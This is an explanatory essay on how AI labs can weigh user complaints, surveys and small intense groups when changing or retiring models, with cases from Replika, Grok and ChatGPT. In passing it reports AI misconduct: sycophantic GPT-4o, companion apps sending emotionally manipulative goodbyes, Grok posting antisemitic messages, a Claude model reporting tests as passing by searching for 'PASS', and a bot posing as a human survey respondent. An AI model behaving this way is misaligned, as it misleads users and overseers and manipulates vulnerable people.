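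Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. Choices aren't always the better evidence, even though people give something up to make them, because menus and defaults shape choices, as they did with GPT-4o, and people sometimes choose things they wish they didn't. A user may be sincere both when they give a flattering answer a thumbs up and when they say in a survey the next day that they want a model to be honest with them.

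Whether the lab should rely on users' past behaviour or their considered opinion depends on its question. Past behaviour is probably the better guide to how many subscribers will leave. If the lab is deciding how readily a model should contradict people, their considered opinion deserves more weight, because the dispute is about whether to give them what pleases them in the moment.

The lab can learn more by comparing what users say they want with how the same users behave. Anthropic may combine participants' answers to its interviewer with summaries of how they use Claude, according to the interviewer's privacy notice. If users who ask for honesty keep rating flattering answers highly, the lab could show them a few of those ratings and ask whether they stand by them.

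### Who writes the questions

A lab that runs its own survey can steer the result without falsifying anything. Support for a warmer personality will probably fall if the question mentions that the warmer version agrees with users' mistakes more often. Mentioning this is misleading unless the lab has evidence for it.

The labs made many such choices in the projects described above. Meta picked the four countries for its 2023 forum, and OpenAI picked the prompts. The public has little reason to assume they chose well. In Anthropic's own survey, only 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, a lower share than for any other institution listed.

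A lab can gain some of the trust it lacks by involving outsiders. For the 2025 forum on AI agents, academics and groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the briefing materials for balance, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. OpenAI released the data from its study, so other researchers can repeat the analysis, but they can't learn how people would have answered questions that OpenAI didn't ask. During a backlash, a lab could let the protesters write a few of the questions, and it could publish the full wording of the questions before it has any results.

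### AI programs that answer surveys

Researchers who run online surveys now have to guard against respondents that are not people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that fills in surveys while posing as a person with a particular age, income and home state. It remembers its earlier answers and types one letter at a time, with occasional mistakes. It passed 99.8 percent of attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless people. On one question, humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. It ran on o4-mini, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available.

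How much such programs distort a survey depends on their share of the responses. Suppose 25 percent of real respondents want a model's old style, and every program gives that answer. If programs supply 5 percent of the responses, measured support rises to about 29 percent. If they supply 40 percent, it rises to 55 percent, and the survey wrongly shows that a majority wants the old style.

Researchers disagree about how common these programs are. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a well-run panel, which tracks its members' identities, devices and behaviour over time. One of these researchers works for Prolific, which supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it. A study that Prolific funded found likely AI text in fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but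 in 16 percent of those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*) that nobody could verify this because Prolific had not let outside researchers use its detector.

The best evidence so far on AI programs answering online surveys comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave their detection tests to 211 people in person and kept five that few people failed. Together these flagged 2.4 percent of the people tested in person. Online, the share flagged ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on Mechanical Turk. Some of those flagged online may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers, so the figures are not exact counts of AI programs, but they do show that the choice of survey supplier matters a great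 deal.

Only one program evaded the tests completely, and its designer knew the tests in advance. Running it cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1, so nobody would do it for the money. But somebody who wanted to change a lab's decision might consider about $600 cheap for 100 false responses.

A lab that draws a random sample from its own accounts is much better protected against fake responses, because a program can't volunteer for the survey. *Public opinion trends in American society* makes the same point about polls in which researchers choose whom to invite. If a lab invites 10,000 of its 100 million users, a campaign with 50,000 fake accounts would receive only about five invitations on average.

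The lab's real users could still have an AI assistant answer the survey, and people who use AI every day may be especially likely to. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45 percent of participants copied or pasted something while answering an open question. That doesn't prove they used AI, but it makes their written answers harder to trust. To check, the lab could phone a few dozen randomly chosen respondents and ask them the same questions.

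## When should a small group of users count for more than its numbers?

Even a perfect survey counts every user equally. It can show that 2 percent of users dislike a change, but not whether the change mildly annoys them or destroys their livelihood. A lab that ignores this difference may seriously harm a few people for a trivial benefit to everyone else. But always giving way to strong feeling would mean serving whoever complains most, and small groups with a lot at stake are unusually effective at complaining.

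### Why small groups organise better

The economist Mancur Olson explained this advantage in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, even those who did nothing, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. The temptation is weaker when each person has a lot to gain and the group is small enough for one person's effort to matter.

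Suppose a change costs 1,000 users $300 a year each and saves a million others 50 cents a year each. (The numbers are invented.) Together, the winners gain $500,000 and the losers lose $300,000. Writing to the lab takes effort worth $2, and each user thinks it would raise the chance of getting their way by one percentage point. That is worth $3 to a loser (1 percent of $300), which is enough to justify writing, but only half a cent to a winner. The lab therefore receives 1,000 complaints and no messages of support, even though the change did more good than harm.

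Posting online takes very little effort, and people also post to vent or to find company, so the calculation won't predict exactly who speaks up.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by whether their costs and benefits fall heavily on a few people (concentrated) or lightly on many (diffuse). His four types also fit changes to a model:

| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's name | Example at a lab |
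|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Client politics | Keeping an expensive old model for a few thousand fans |
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | Making a model flatter everyone less, which upsets users attached to its old manner |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | Allowing darker fiction, which novelists want and a victims' group opposes |
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian politics | Making all answers slightly shorter |

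Wilson called the second type entrepreneurial because the many people who benefit slightly rarely defend the policy themselves, so somebody else, such as a campaigner or a journalist, has to take up their cause. At a lab, that person may be a safety researcher with survey data.

A lab can give a small group what it wants without being captured by it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss require evidence, to show capture, that regulation repeatedly favours an industry over the public interest because of the industry's own efforts. By the same standard, a small group has captured a lab if its pressure repeatedly leads the lab to favour it at the expense of the other people the lab answers to. A single concession doesn't meet this standard, and neither does agreeing with a small group that is right. The group could be ordinary users, a few large customers,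 or the lab's owner.

### Do decision-makers mistake the people they hear from for the public?

An organised group can influence decision-makers without threatening or paying them if those decision-makers believe it speaks for everyone. Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, collected 3,765 surveys from American politicians in 2012 and 2014, mostly state legislators and candidates for those seats. The politicians estimated the percentage of people in their districts who supported various policies, and the researchers compared these estimates with large public opinion surveys.

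The politicians often badly misjudged public opinion. In the average district, 84 percent of people supported background checks for all gun sales, but the politicians' average guess was 48 percent. Support for banning assault rifles was 57 percent, and they guessed 39 percent. Politicians in both parties overestimated support for conservative positions on almost every issue, and Republicans overestimated it by more.

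Broockman and Skovron suggest that this happened partly because conservatives were more likely to contact officials. In a 2008 survey, Republicans made up 50 percent of people in districts with a Republican member of Congress, but 62 percent of those who had contacted the member. Gun owners who belonged to the National Rifle Association were nearly four times as likely as people without guns to have contacted an official about gun policy.

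Contact alone probably can't explain the largest errors. If politicians had treated the people who contacted them as a fair sample, opponents of background checks would have needed to contact them at nearly six times the rate of supporters to make 84 percent support look like 48 percent. That is a bigger gap in contact rates than the one between NRA members and people without guns, and some NRA members support the checks.

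Evidence from other countries also counts against this explanation. *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative* (Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Of these politicians, 81 percent overestimated how conservative the public was, but conservative citizens were not consistently more likely to have contacted a politician.

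Politicians may instead be assuming that other people think as they do. In Dias, Lucas and Sheffer's *Beyond the mean* (2026), 788 Canadian local politicians estimated where their average constituent stood between left and right, and drew how all their constituents were spread along that scale. They began their drawings with people whose views resembled their own. Drawing the whole spread halved the conservative bias. Alexander Furnas, a political scientist interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, found that officials, lobbyists and media figures also overestimate how much the public agrees with them.

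Another political scientist, Adam Zelizer, argues that what looks like conservative bias is really "midpoint bias", according to Not Another Politics Podcast's *Do Politicians Really Have A Conservative Bias?* (2025). A pull towards 50 percent would explain the guess about background checks, but not the one about assault rifles, which was past the midpoint, at 39 percent.

Decision-makers also have to judge whose views a letter represents. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed 101 senior congressional aides from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6 percent. Many offices log every letter and call and use the tallies to advise the member. Yet the aides were no better than the state politicians at estimating opinion, and 91 percent underestimated their constituents' support for background checks. Aides who relied more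 on business and conservative groups tended to make larger errors.

In an experiment within the survey, each aide imagined receiving letters about a bill, and the researchers randomly varied who had sent them. When the letters came from employees of a large local company, 62 percent of aides considered them very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions. The figure was 34 percent for letters from ordinary constituents and 29 percent for letters from members of a non-profit group. There is no obvious reason why one company's employees should represent a district better than its residents do. The exact percentages are uncertain because each group contained only 17 to 36 aides and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance.

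A lab's staff probably use AI far more than most customers do, so they could misjudge what customers want before reading any complaints. They may also assume that all developers share a well-known developer's complaint.

### The case for counting intensity

Suppose a change affects 100 users. It benefits 98 of them by 0.5 units each and costs the other two 50 units each. A vote would approve it by 98 to 2, but its total effect is a loss:

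98 × 0.5 − 2 × 50 = 49 − 100 = −51

The political theorist Robert Dahl asked in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) what a democracy should do when a minority cares far more about an issue than the majority does. Counting everyone equally gives a mild preference the same weight as a desperate need.

Adding up gains and losses protects the two users only because the group is small. If the change affected 1,000 users and still hurt only two, the others would gain 499 units, for a net gain of 399, but the two would be just as badly off. At the scale of ChatGPT, a tiny convenience for everyone else could outweigh almost any injury to a few people. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects such sums in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines a man receiving painful electric shocks in a television station during a World Cup match, and argues that we should rescue him even if this interrupts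 the broadcast for millions of viewers. If Scanlon is right, a lab should not trade a serious harm against many small benefits.

Even for smaller losses, the calculation requires measuring different people's frustration on a common scale, which nobody can do. The lab mostly has to rely on people's own reports, and people who know that strong feelings count have a reason to exaggerate. In the example, the result changes if the two users' true loss is less than 24.5 units each, so they could block a beneficial change by reporting slightly more than double their true losses.

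A lab can discourage people from exaggerating how much they care. One method, quadratic voting, gives everyone the same number of credits, say 100, to spend on several proposals, and casting n votes on a proposal uses n² credits. Someone can cast ten votes on one proposal or five on each of four. People who try to vote heavily on everything soon run out. But the method fails if one person can open several accounts, since ten accounts could cast 100 votes on a single proposal. Charging money for an option also reveals how much people want it, but favours those who can afford to pay.

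How long the loss lasts also matters. If the 98 users each gain 0.5 units every month and the other two each lose 50 units only once, the total gain exceeds the total loss in the third month. If the two each lose 50 units every month, the total loss always exceeds the total gain.

A harder objection is that the product may have created users' strong feelings. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) describes research in which many AI companion apps responded to users' goodbyes with emotionally manipulative messages. Users then stayed longer, and in some cases their activity after the goodbye rose up to 14-fold. If a lab treated these users' attachment as a reason to keep the manipulation, the most manipulative product would get the strongest protection. The users' real distress at losing the behaviour is a good reason to withdraw it gently, but it doesn't justify keeping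 it.

### Replika's users and their grief

Replika, an app marketed as "The AI companion who cares", shows why the intensity of users' reactions can deserve weight and why it is hard to interpret. About half of its users consider themselves in a romantic relationship with their companion. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Its maker, Luka, then removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, worldwide.

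*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that companions that used to flirt back began replying "let's change the subject". Users did not know why, or how long the change would last. Some described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, Luka let anyone who had signed up before February 1 return to the earlier version.

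De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 people from Reddit communities about Replika. On average, these users felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend. The researchers do not claim that such users resemble the general population. They propose that an update hurts when users feel that their companion has become someone else, so even an update that only adds a feature could hurt.

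*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) also compares Reddit posts from before and after the update. The share of posts about mental health rose fivefold but remained small, going from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of the total.

A larger study by De Freitas and his colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, covers both Replika and ChatGPT. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes how they analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after Replika's 2023 update and the launch of GPT-5:

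| | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% | About 20% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% | About 15% |

The sudden rise is good evidence that the updates upset people, but it doesn't show how many, since a few prolific users could have written many of the extra posts. De Freitas notes that Reddit users select themselves and that the study measured language, not clinical symptoms. He expects the average user to react less strongly. The study also can't show whether the distress lasted beyond the first month.

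Some of these users were attached to a product that may have been hurting them. Scientific American describes an analysis of early posts in which many users praised Replika's support for their mental health, but one said it had told them to cut themselves with a razor. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research in which Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. The app may not have caused this, since interviewees often said they were already lonely or grieving when they turned to an AI companion.

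The Replika users had a strong case even though nobody knew how many they were. Luka had sold them the feature, encouraged the attachment and withdrawn it without a clear explanation. Luka restored it only for people who had joined before the change, which suited the users' case because later customers had never relied on the feature. But the users' grief was not a reason to dismiss the regulator's concern about children, who were not the ones campaigning. Italy fined Luka 5 million euros in 2025, and Boles reports that the app is still banned there.

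Luka could also have prepared users for the change. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that no companion platform had designed a way for these relationships to end.

### Grok's owner complains

The people with the most influence over a model may be a small group that isn't vulnerable. Elon Musk controls xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and X, the social network where Grok answers users' posts. In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer a "major fail", accused Grok of repeating "legacy media" and said he was working on it. Prominent conservative users also complained about Grok's sources.

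In early July, xAI instructed Grok in its system prompt to assume media viewpoints were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic messages and praising Hitler. xAI apologised and removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims. It blamed a separate update, active for 16 hours, that had led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users, and said the underlying model was not at fault.

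The New York Times tested successive versions of Grok on 41 political questions for *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025). By July 11, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third. xAI says it wants Grok to seek the truth and be politically neutral, so it sees such changes as correcting a bias.

The sequence of events suggests that complaints from Musk and his allies carried unusual weight. Showing capture would also require evidence that the changes made Grok worse for everyone else. A shift to the right isn't enough, since the earlier answers could have leaned left. But the original dispute was about facts, so xAI could have checked Grok's answer against records of political attacks, and an unknown user with the same evidence should have got the same result. The instruction about media bias was also much broader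 than the complaint, because it could affect any answer that drew on the news.

### ChatGPT's restrictions for adults

Adults who use ChatGPT disagree about whether it restricts them too much or too little. After OpenAI tightened its safeguards in 2025, many users complained that it was treating them like children. In October, Sam Altman conceded that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful to many people who had no mental health problems. He promised to relax them and said verified adults would be able to generate erotica from December.

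In September 2026, the Brazilian newspaper Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* that the "adult mode" had no launch date after repeated delays, and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

OpenAI released a stricter version for teenagers in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically places people in this version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the teen version is not allowed to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings.

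Some critics want similar protection for adults. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teen version proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults because those features are profitable. The teen version doesn't prove that motive, since a restriction that suits a 14-year-old may get in the way of a nurse or a novelist. But Elgan has a good case for letting adults choose the stricter version.

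The adults who want fewer restrictions don't all have equally strong claims. Someone who can't discuss their own sexual assault because the model keeps changing the subject may be losing help they need, while someone who wants erotica for entertainment is expressing a taste. A lab that counts both complaints as "too many refusals" will miss the difference. It also has to consider people in crisis, who may be glad of a safeguard only afterwards and are unlikely to campaign for one.

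### Which claims deserve extra weight

Some claims deserve attention even when only a few people make them, and most of these can be checked without measuring anyone's feelings:

| Claim | Why a small number can be enough | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The change causes serious harm | Small benefits to others don't make up for it | Medical or financial records, conversations that users agree to share, comparison with people who did not get the change |
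| The change shuts out disabled users | Other users have alternatives that these users lack | Tests with the affected users and their equipment |
| The lab encouraged people to rely on the feature | People spent money or effort because of what the lab told them | Advertisements, sales pages and executives' promises |
| The process was unfair | The lab owes notice and honesty to each user | The lab's own announcements and internal records |

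Suppose a new layout pleases 99.5 percent of users but stops a blind user's screen reader from reading tables aloud. A poll about the layout is irrelevant to that problem. The lab should fix the tables but can keep the layout.

The remedy should fit the claim. If the lab gave too little notice, it can delay the change. If people paid for a year of a feature that disappeared after two months, the lab can refund them. Neither claim entitles users to keep the old behaviour forever, though campaigners often ask for that.

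A preference for a certain tone or length of answer is a weaker claim. It still counts, but no more than another user's opposite preference, however often the person who holds it posts. A wish for flattery is weaker still if the flattery leads the user to stop taking medication or turn against a spouse. Adults are entitled to make some bad choices, so a lab should be slow to overrule them when the risk is small and falls only on themselves. That argument doesn't cover harm to the spouse, and it is less convincing when the model has misled the user about the risk.

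### When optional settings help

In the 100-user example, the best solution may be to give the 98 the new version and let the other two keep the old one. The total gain is then 49 units, minus the cost of running both. Giving users a choice also spares the lab from deciding whose taste is better, and it works well for things like tone, length and whether the model uses people's names.

But many people never change a setting, so the default still decides what most users get. Adding options can also make a model harder to test. Ten settings with two positions each produce 1,024 combinations, and a fault may appear in only one of them. A setting can also affect people who didn't choose it. OpenAI's optional "Nerdy" personality, for instance, left later models with a habit of mentioning goblins to everyone.

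Offering different options to different age groups depends on being able to tell the groups apart. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million adult users and 10 million teenagers, and its software misclassifies 2 percent of the adults and 10 percent of the teenagers. It would then restrict 2 million adults by mistake and give 1 million teenagers the adult version. The lab could set the software to treat more uncertain cases as teenagers, which would catch more of the teenagers but also restrict more adults.

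Even users in the right group are protected only if the setting works. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens and called it an unacceptable risk. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the promised safeguards did not work as described. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the chatbot failed in five key areas. Parents who trust such a setting may supervise their children less than they would have without it.

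Optional settings are least suitable when the behaviour is dangerous. If a lab removes flattery by default but offers it as a choice, the people most likely to turn it back on include those who depend on it. The lab's overall statistics would improve because the average user would be safer, but the users at greatest risk would still be flattered.

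## What should a lab do between the first complaints and its decision?

A lab usually has to respond to a backlash before it knows whether the complaints are right. It helps to check for faults before running a survey, because an engineer can confirm some faults within an hour, while a survey takes days and can't show whether anything is broken.

Take an invented lab with 10 million users. On a Monday it releases an update that shortens its model's answers, and by Wednesday it has received 12,000 angry messages. It could work through nine steps:

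1. Record what people claim.
2. Sort the claims by type.
3. Try to reproduce the alleged faults.
4. Group duplicates and count people instead of posts.
5. Check that the senders are real.
6. Ask a sample of users who have not complained.
7. Compare the protesters' request with the lab's published principles.
8. Decide.
9. Answer the main points in public.

### Recording, sorting and testing the claims

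Staff write down each claim separately, with the date, the model version and the user's settings, because a summary such as "users hate the update" would lose these details. In the example, people claim that the model leaves steps out of long instructions, that it sounds curt, that missing steps have ruined their work, and that nobody warned them. If a complaint describes a danger to life, such as a step missing from instructions for taking a medicine, the lab should withdraw the update that day and investigate afterwards.

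These claims are about a fault, a preference, a harm and unfair treatment, so each needs different evidence. If the lab's own announcements show that it gave no warning, it owes users an apology and perhaps a delay, even if the update is excellent. If every message were about missing steps, the lab could skip the survey.

Angry complaints about a new release often mix claims that staff can test with claims they can't. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collects complaints that users posted on the forum Hacker News over two days in September. Someone called Claude Fable 5.1 "absolutely horrendous", which gives an engineer nothing to test. A more useful complaint was that one of Anthropic's Opus models had run a set of software tests, searched the results for the word "PASS" and missed the tests that failed. An engineer could recreate that situation and watch what the model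 does.

Testers try to reproduce a fault by running the same requests on the old and new versions. OpenAI similarly advises developers who are switching models to run representative requests on both and compare the answers, speed and cost. If the new version leaves out steps that the old one includes, the lab has to repair or withdraw the update, even if only three people complained.

### How far uproar should change the lab's estimate

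Suppose that 10 percent of the lab's releases have a serious fault. Uproar follows 80 percent of the faulty releases and 30 percent of the sound ones. When testers investigate, they reproduce the alleged fault in 70 percent of faulty releases. They also appear to reproduce one in 5 percent of sound releases, for instance because the model happened to give a few bad answers during the test. Among 2,000 releases, the results would be:

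| | Faulty releases | Sound releases | Chance of a serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| All releases | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |
| Uproar follows | 160 | 540 | 23% |
| Uproar follows and testers reproduce the fault | 112 | 27 | 81% |
| Uproar follows but testers can't reproduce it | 48 | 513 | 9% |

The uproar more than doubles the estimated chance of a fault, but the release is still probably sound. The test changes the estimate much more, because testers are 14 times as likely to reproduce a fault in a faulty release as in a sound one, while uproar is 2.7 times as likely after a faulty release as after a sound one. If testers can't reproduce a fault, the estimate drops to slightly below its level before the uproar.

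Failing to reproduce a fault is much less reassuring when the fault is hard to trigger, as with the Claude Code bug that appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour. If testers could reproduce only 20 percent of such faults, a failed attempt would lower the chance that the fault is real only from 23 percent to 20. The lab would need to find out more about the affected users' setups before dismissing their reports.

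Now suppose that users start protesting at almost every change, so that uproar follows 95 percent of faulty releases and 90 percent of sound ones. Uproar then raises the estimated chance of a fault from 10 percent to only about 10.5 percent. The test is as informative as before, but reproducing the fault now raises the estimate to 62 percent instead of 81 percent because the starting estimate is lower.

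A lab can use its past releases to estimate how often a release draws uproar and how often those that do prove faulty. It will probably miss some faults, though, and count those releases as sound.

### Reversing a change temporarily

The lab doesn't have to be sure of a fault before it brings the old version back for a week. Suppose that leaving a serious fault in place for a week is five times as bad as withdrawing a sound update for a week. If p is the chance of a fault, the lab should reverse the update when:

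5 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

This is true when p is above one in six, or about 17 percent. In the example, uproar alone raises p to 23 percent, which justifies a temporary reversal. If testers then fail to reproduce an ordinary fault, p falls to 9 percent and the lab can release the update again. If users protest at everything, uproar never raises p above 17 percent, so it can't justify even a temporary reversal.

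Whether to bring back the old version also depends on what the update was for. If the update stopped the model from encouraging delusions, bringing back the old version could be as harmful as leaving a fault in the new one. The lab would then need to think a fault more likely than not before it reversed the update.

Labs can reverse recent changes quickly. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it. The company had meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but its automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. The previous version was still available to restore, as it had been with the flattering GPT-4o that April.

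Restoring a retired model costs more. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic as explaining that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. A lab could therefore keep the previous version ready to run for a few weeks after each release, when serious complaints are most likely to arrive.

A temporary reversal also needs a stated purpose and an end date, or users will reasonably treat it as permanent. OpenAI set no end date when it restored GPT-4o in August 2025.

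### Counting people and asking the rest

While testers look for the fault, other staff can work out how many people have complained. Suppose 7,000 of the 12,000 messages are copies of one petition, and all 12,000 come from 4,000 accounts. Those accounts are 0.04 percent of the lab's users, too few to show what most users want. If 400,000 accounts had complained, at least 4 percent of users would object, and the lab would have good reason to pause the update even if testers hadn't reproduced the fault.

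The lab then checks whether the accounts belong to real people who have used the new version. If 500 of the 4,000 accounts look automated, removing them leaves 3,500 and doesn't change the decision. If 3,900 look automated, the lab has little reason to believe that the protest was widespread, and it should publish that finding. It should still investigate the missing steps, because a fake campaign can be about a real fault.

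Only a survey of randomly chosen users can show how many people prefer longer answers. Before seeing any results, the lab should write down what it will do with them. It might keep the update as it is if fewer than 10 percent prefer longer answers, add a length setting if 10 to 50 percent do, and change the default if more than half do. Otherwise, staff who like the new version could decide afterwards that 30 percent is a small number. In the example, 18 percent prefer longer answers, so the lab adds a setting.

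### Comparing the request with published principles

A lab that has published its principles can check whether the protesters want it to follow those principles or change them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". The Spec separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. A request for longer answers is about a default, so a lab with similar principles could grant it easily. If the protesters wanted the model to agree with them when they were wrong, the request would conflict with the principle against sycophancy. The lab would have to argue for changing that principle before granting the request, even if a majority in the survey supported it.

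A company may already know that its model doesn't match its published principles. OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so a model may not yet have had the relevant training. Users can still fairly ask when that training will happen.

Published principles don't settle every dispute. OpenAI notes that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, so it offers little help when people object to a model's retirement. The Spec also now gives users less to cite when they find the model curt, because OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style when it reorganised the document around five values in October 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

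### Deciding and replying

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and people from many departments approve the final version. A decision about a backlash would benefit from a similarly broad group. The team that built the update has an interest in defending it, so someone who did not work on the release should have the final say on whether the evidence supports keeping it. The group should record its reasons and what new evidence would make it reconsider.

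The public reply can be short. The invented lab might write:

> The update caused the model to leave steps out of long instructions. We have reproduced the problem and fixed it. In a random sample of users, 18 percent preferred longer answers, so shorter answers will stay the default and we have added a length setting. We should have given notice of the change. Anyone whose paid work was affected can get a refund.

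This answers each of the four claims separately, so readers can see which ones the lab accepted. It also gives critics something specific to challenge, such as the wording of the survey. Their replies can also change the decision. If users say the fix doesn't work for instructions in Spanish, the lab has a new claim to record and test.

US agencies have to answer the main objections to a rule, but labs have no comparable obligation, and the quality of their explanations varies. Willison (2025) criticised OpenAI's first post about the sycophantic GPT-4o as "relatively thin". He was delighted with the second, which explained how the company trains and tests updates, and he compared it to a good report on a service outage.

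### How much notice labs give

Labs have published parts of such a procedure. OpenAI makes its most precise commitments to developers who connect their own software to its models through its API. It promises them at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires it to act faster. It may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice.

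In practice, the notice varies:

| Model | Where OpenAI retired it | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | API | 6 months |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | API | 3 months |
| o3 | ChatGPT | 90 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ChatGPT | 30 days |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | 15 days |
| GPT-5.5 | ChatGPT | None in the release note |

OpenAI gave three months' notice, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027, before shutting down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the API. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that this is half the minimum OpenAI's own policy promises, and that the company gave no reason. Safety or compliance could justify the shorter notice, but OpenAI has cited neither. A published minimum is still useful because outsiders can spot the shortfall by comparing two dates.

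ChatGPT users lost GPT-5.5 on October 14 as well, the day the release note appeared. According to CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5*, OpenAI said when it launched GPT-5.1 that it would give people "ample space" to evaluate new models. It did so in May 2026 by letting paying subscribers keep GPT-5.3 for another three months (Quartz, 2026). Businesses and universities can get more flexibility by switching on some older models for a limited period while they finish projects, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

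### What happens to retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that retiring a model has downsides even when its replacement is clearly more capable. It promised to keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model about its retirement. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

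Keeping the weights lets a lab correct a mistaken retirement years later, but it doesn't help someone who needs the model this week. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the downsides for users who value a particular model and says Anthropic hopes to make past models available again, but sets no date. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the promises as going beyond anything he had seen at other labs, but wanted practical ways to preserve some access.

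GPT-4o's supporters now want something similar from OpenAI. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that a campaigner called BlueBeba proposed an archive policy in October under which OpenAI would release the weights of retired models, but not their training data or methods. OpenAI would no longer have to pay to run GPT-4o, but it could never recall the weights after releasing them, so it would first have to settle whether the model was dangerous to some users. If OpenAI stored the weights privately instead, it could settle that question later.

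### Change logs, trials and outside review

OpenAI also publishes successive versions of its Model Spec, so outsiders can see which rules have changed. In February 2025 OpenAI said it would no longer write a blog post about every revision, but it did write one for the October 2026 version. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists new and retired sections. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions directly and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach a reader what to do in difficult cases.

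These logs record what changed but often not why. On the day of the Spec revision, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 would give free users shorter and less flattering answers. The note specified which plans were affected but not whether complaints, a survey or internal tests had led to the change, so a user who had complained about flattery could not tell whether the complaint had made any difference.

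Trials before release have grown since OpenAI promised an opt-in testing phase in 2025. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 "trusted early-access partners" and had outside testers try to make the model misbehave. Partners using the model for real work can find faults that a fixed set of questions would miss. But OpenAI chose the partners, and they may not have included people hoping to keep an older model.

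The outside testers examined GPT-5.5 but not how OpenAI interprets complaints. A lab could ask an independent reviewer to read a random sample of messages under a confidentiality agreement, then report whether the lab sorted and counted them fairly.

None of these policies commits a lab to answering the main objections to a change, or to saying beforehand what evidence would make it reverse the change. OpenAI's second post on sycophancy shows that a company can give a detailed answer, but OpenAI was explaining a mistake it had already admitted. Users need an answer at least as much when the lab rejects their request.

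### Speed and gaming

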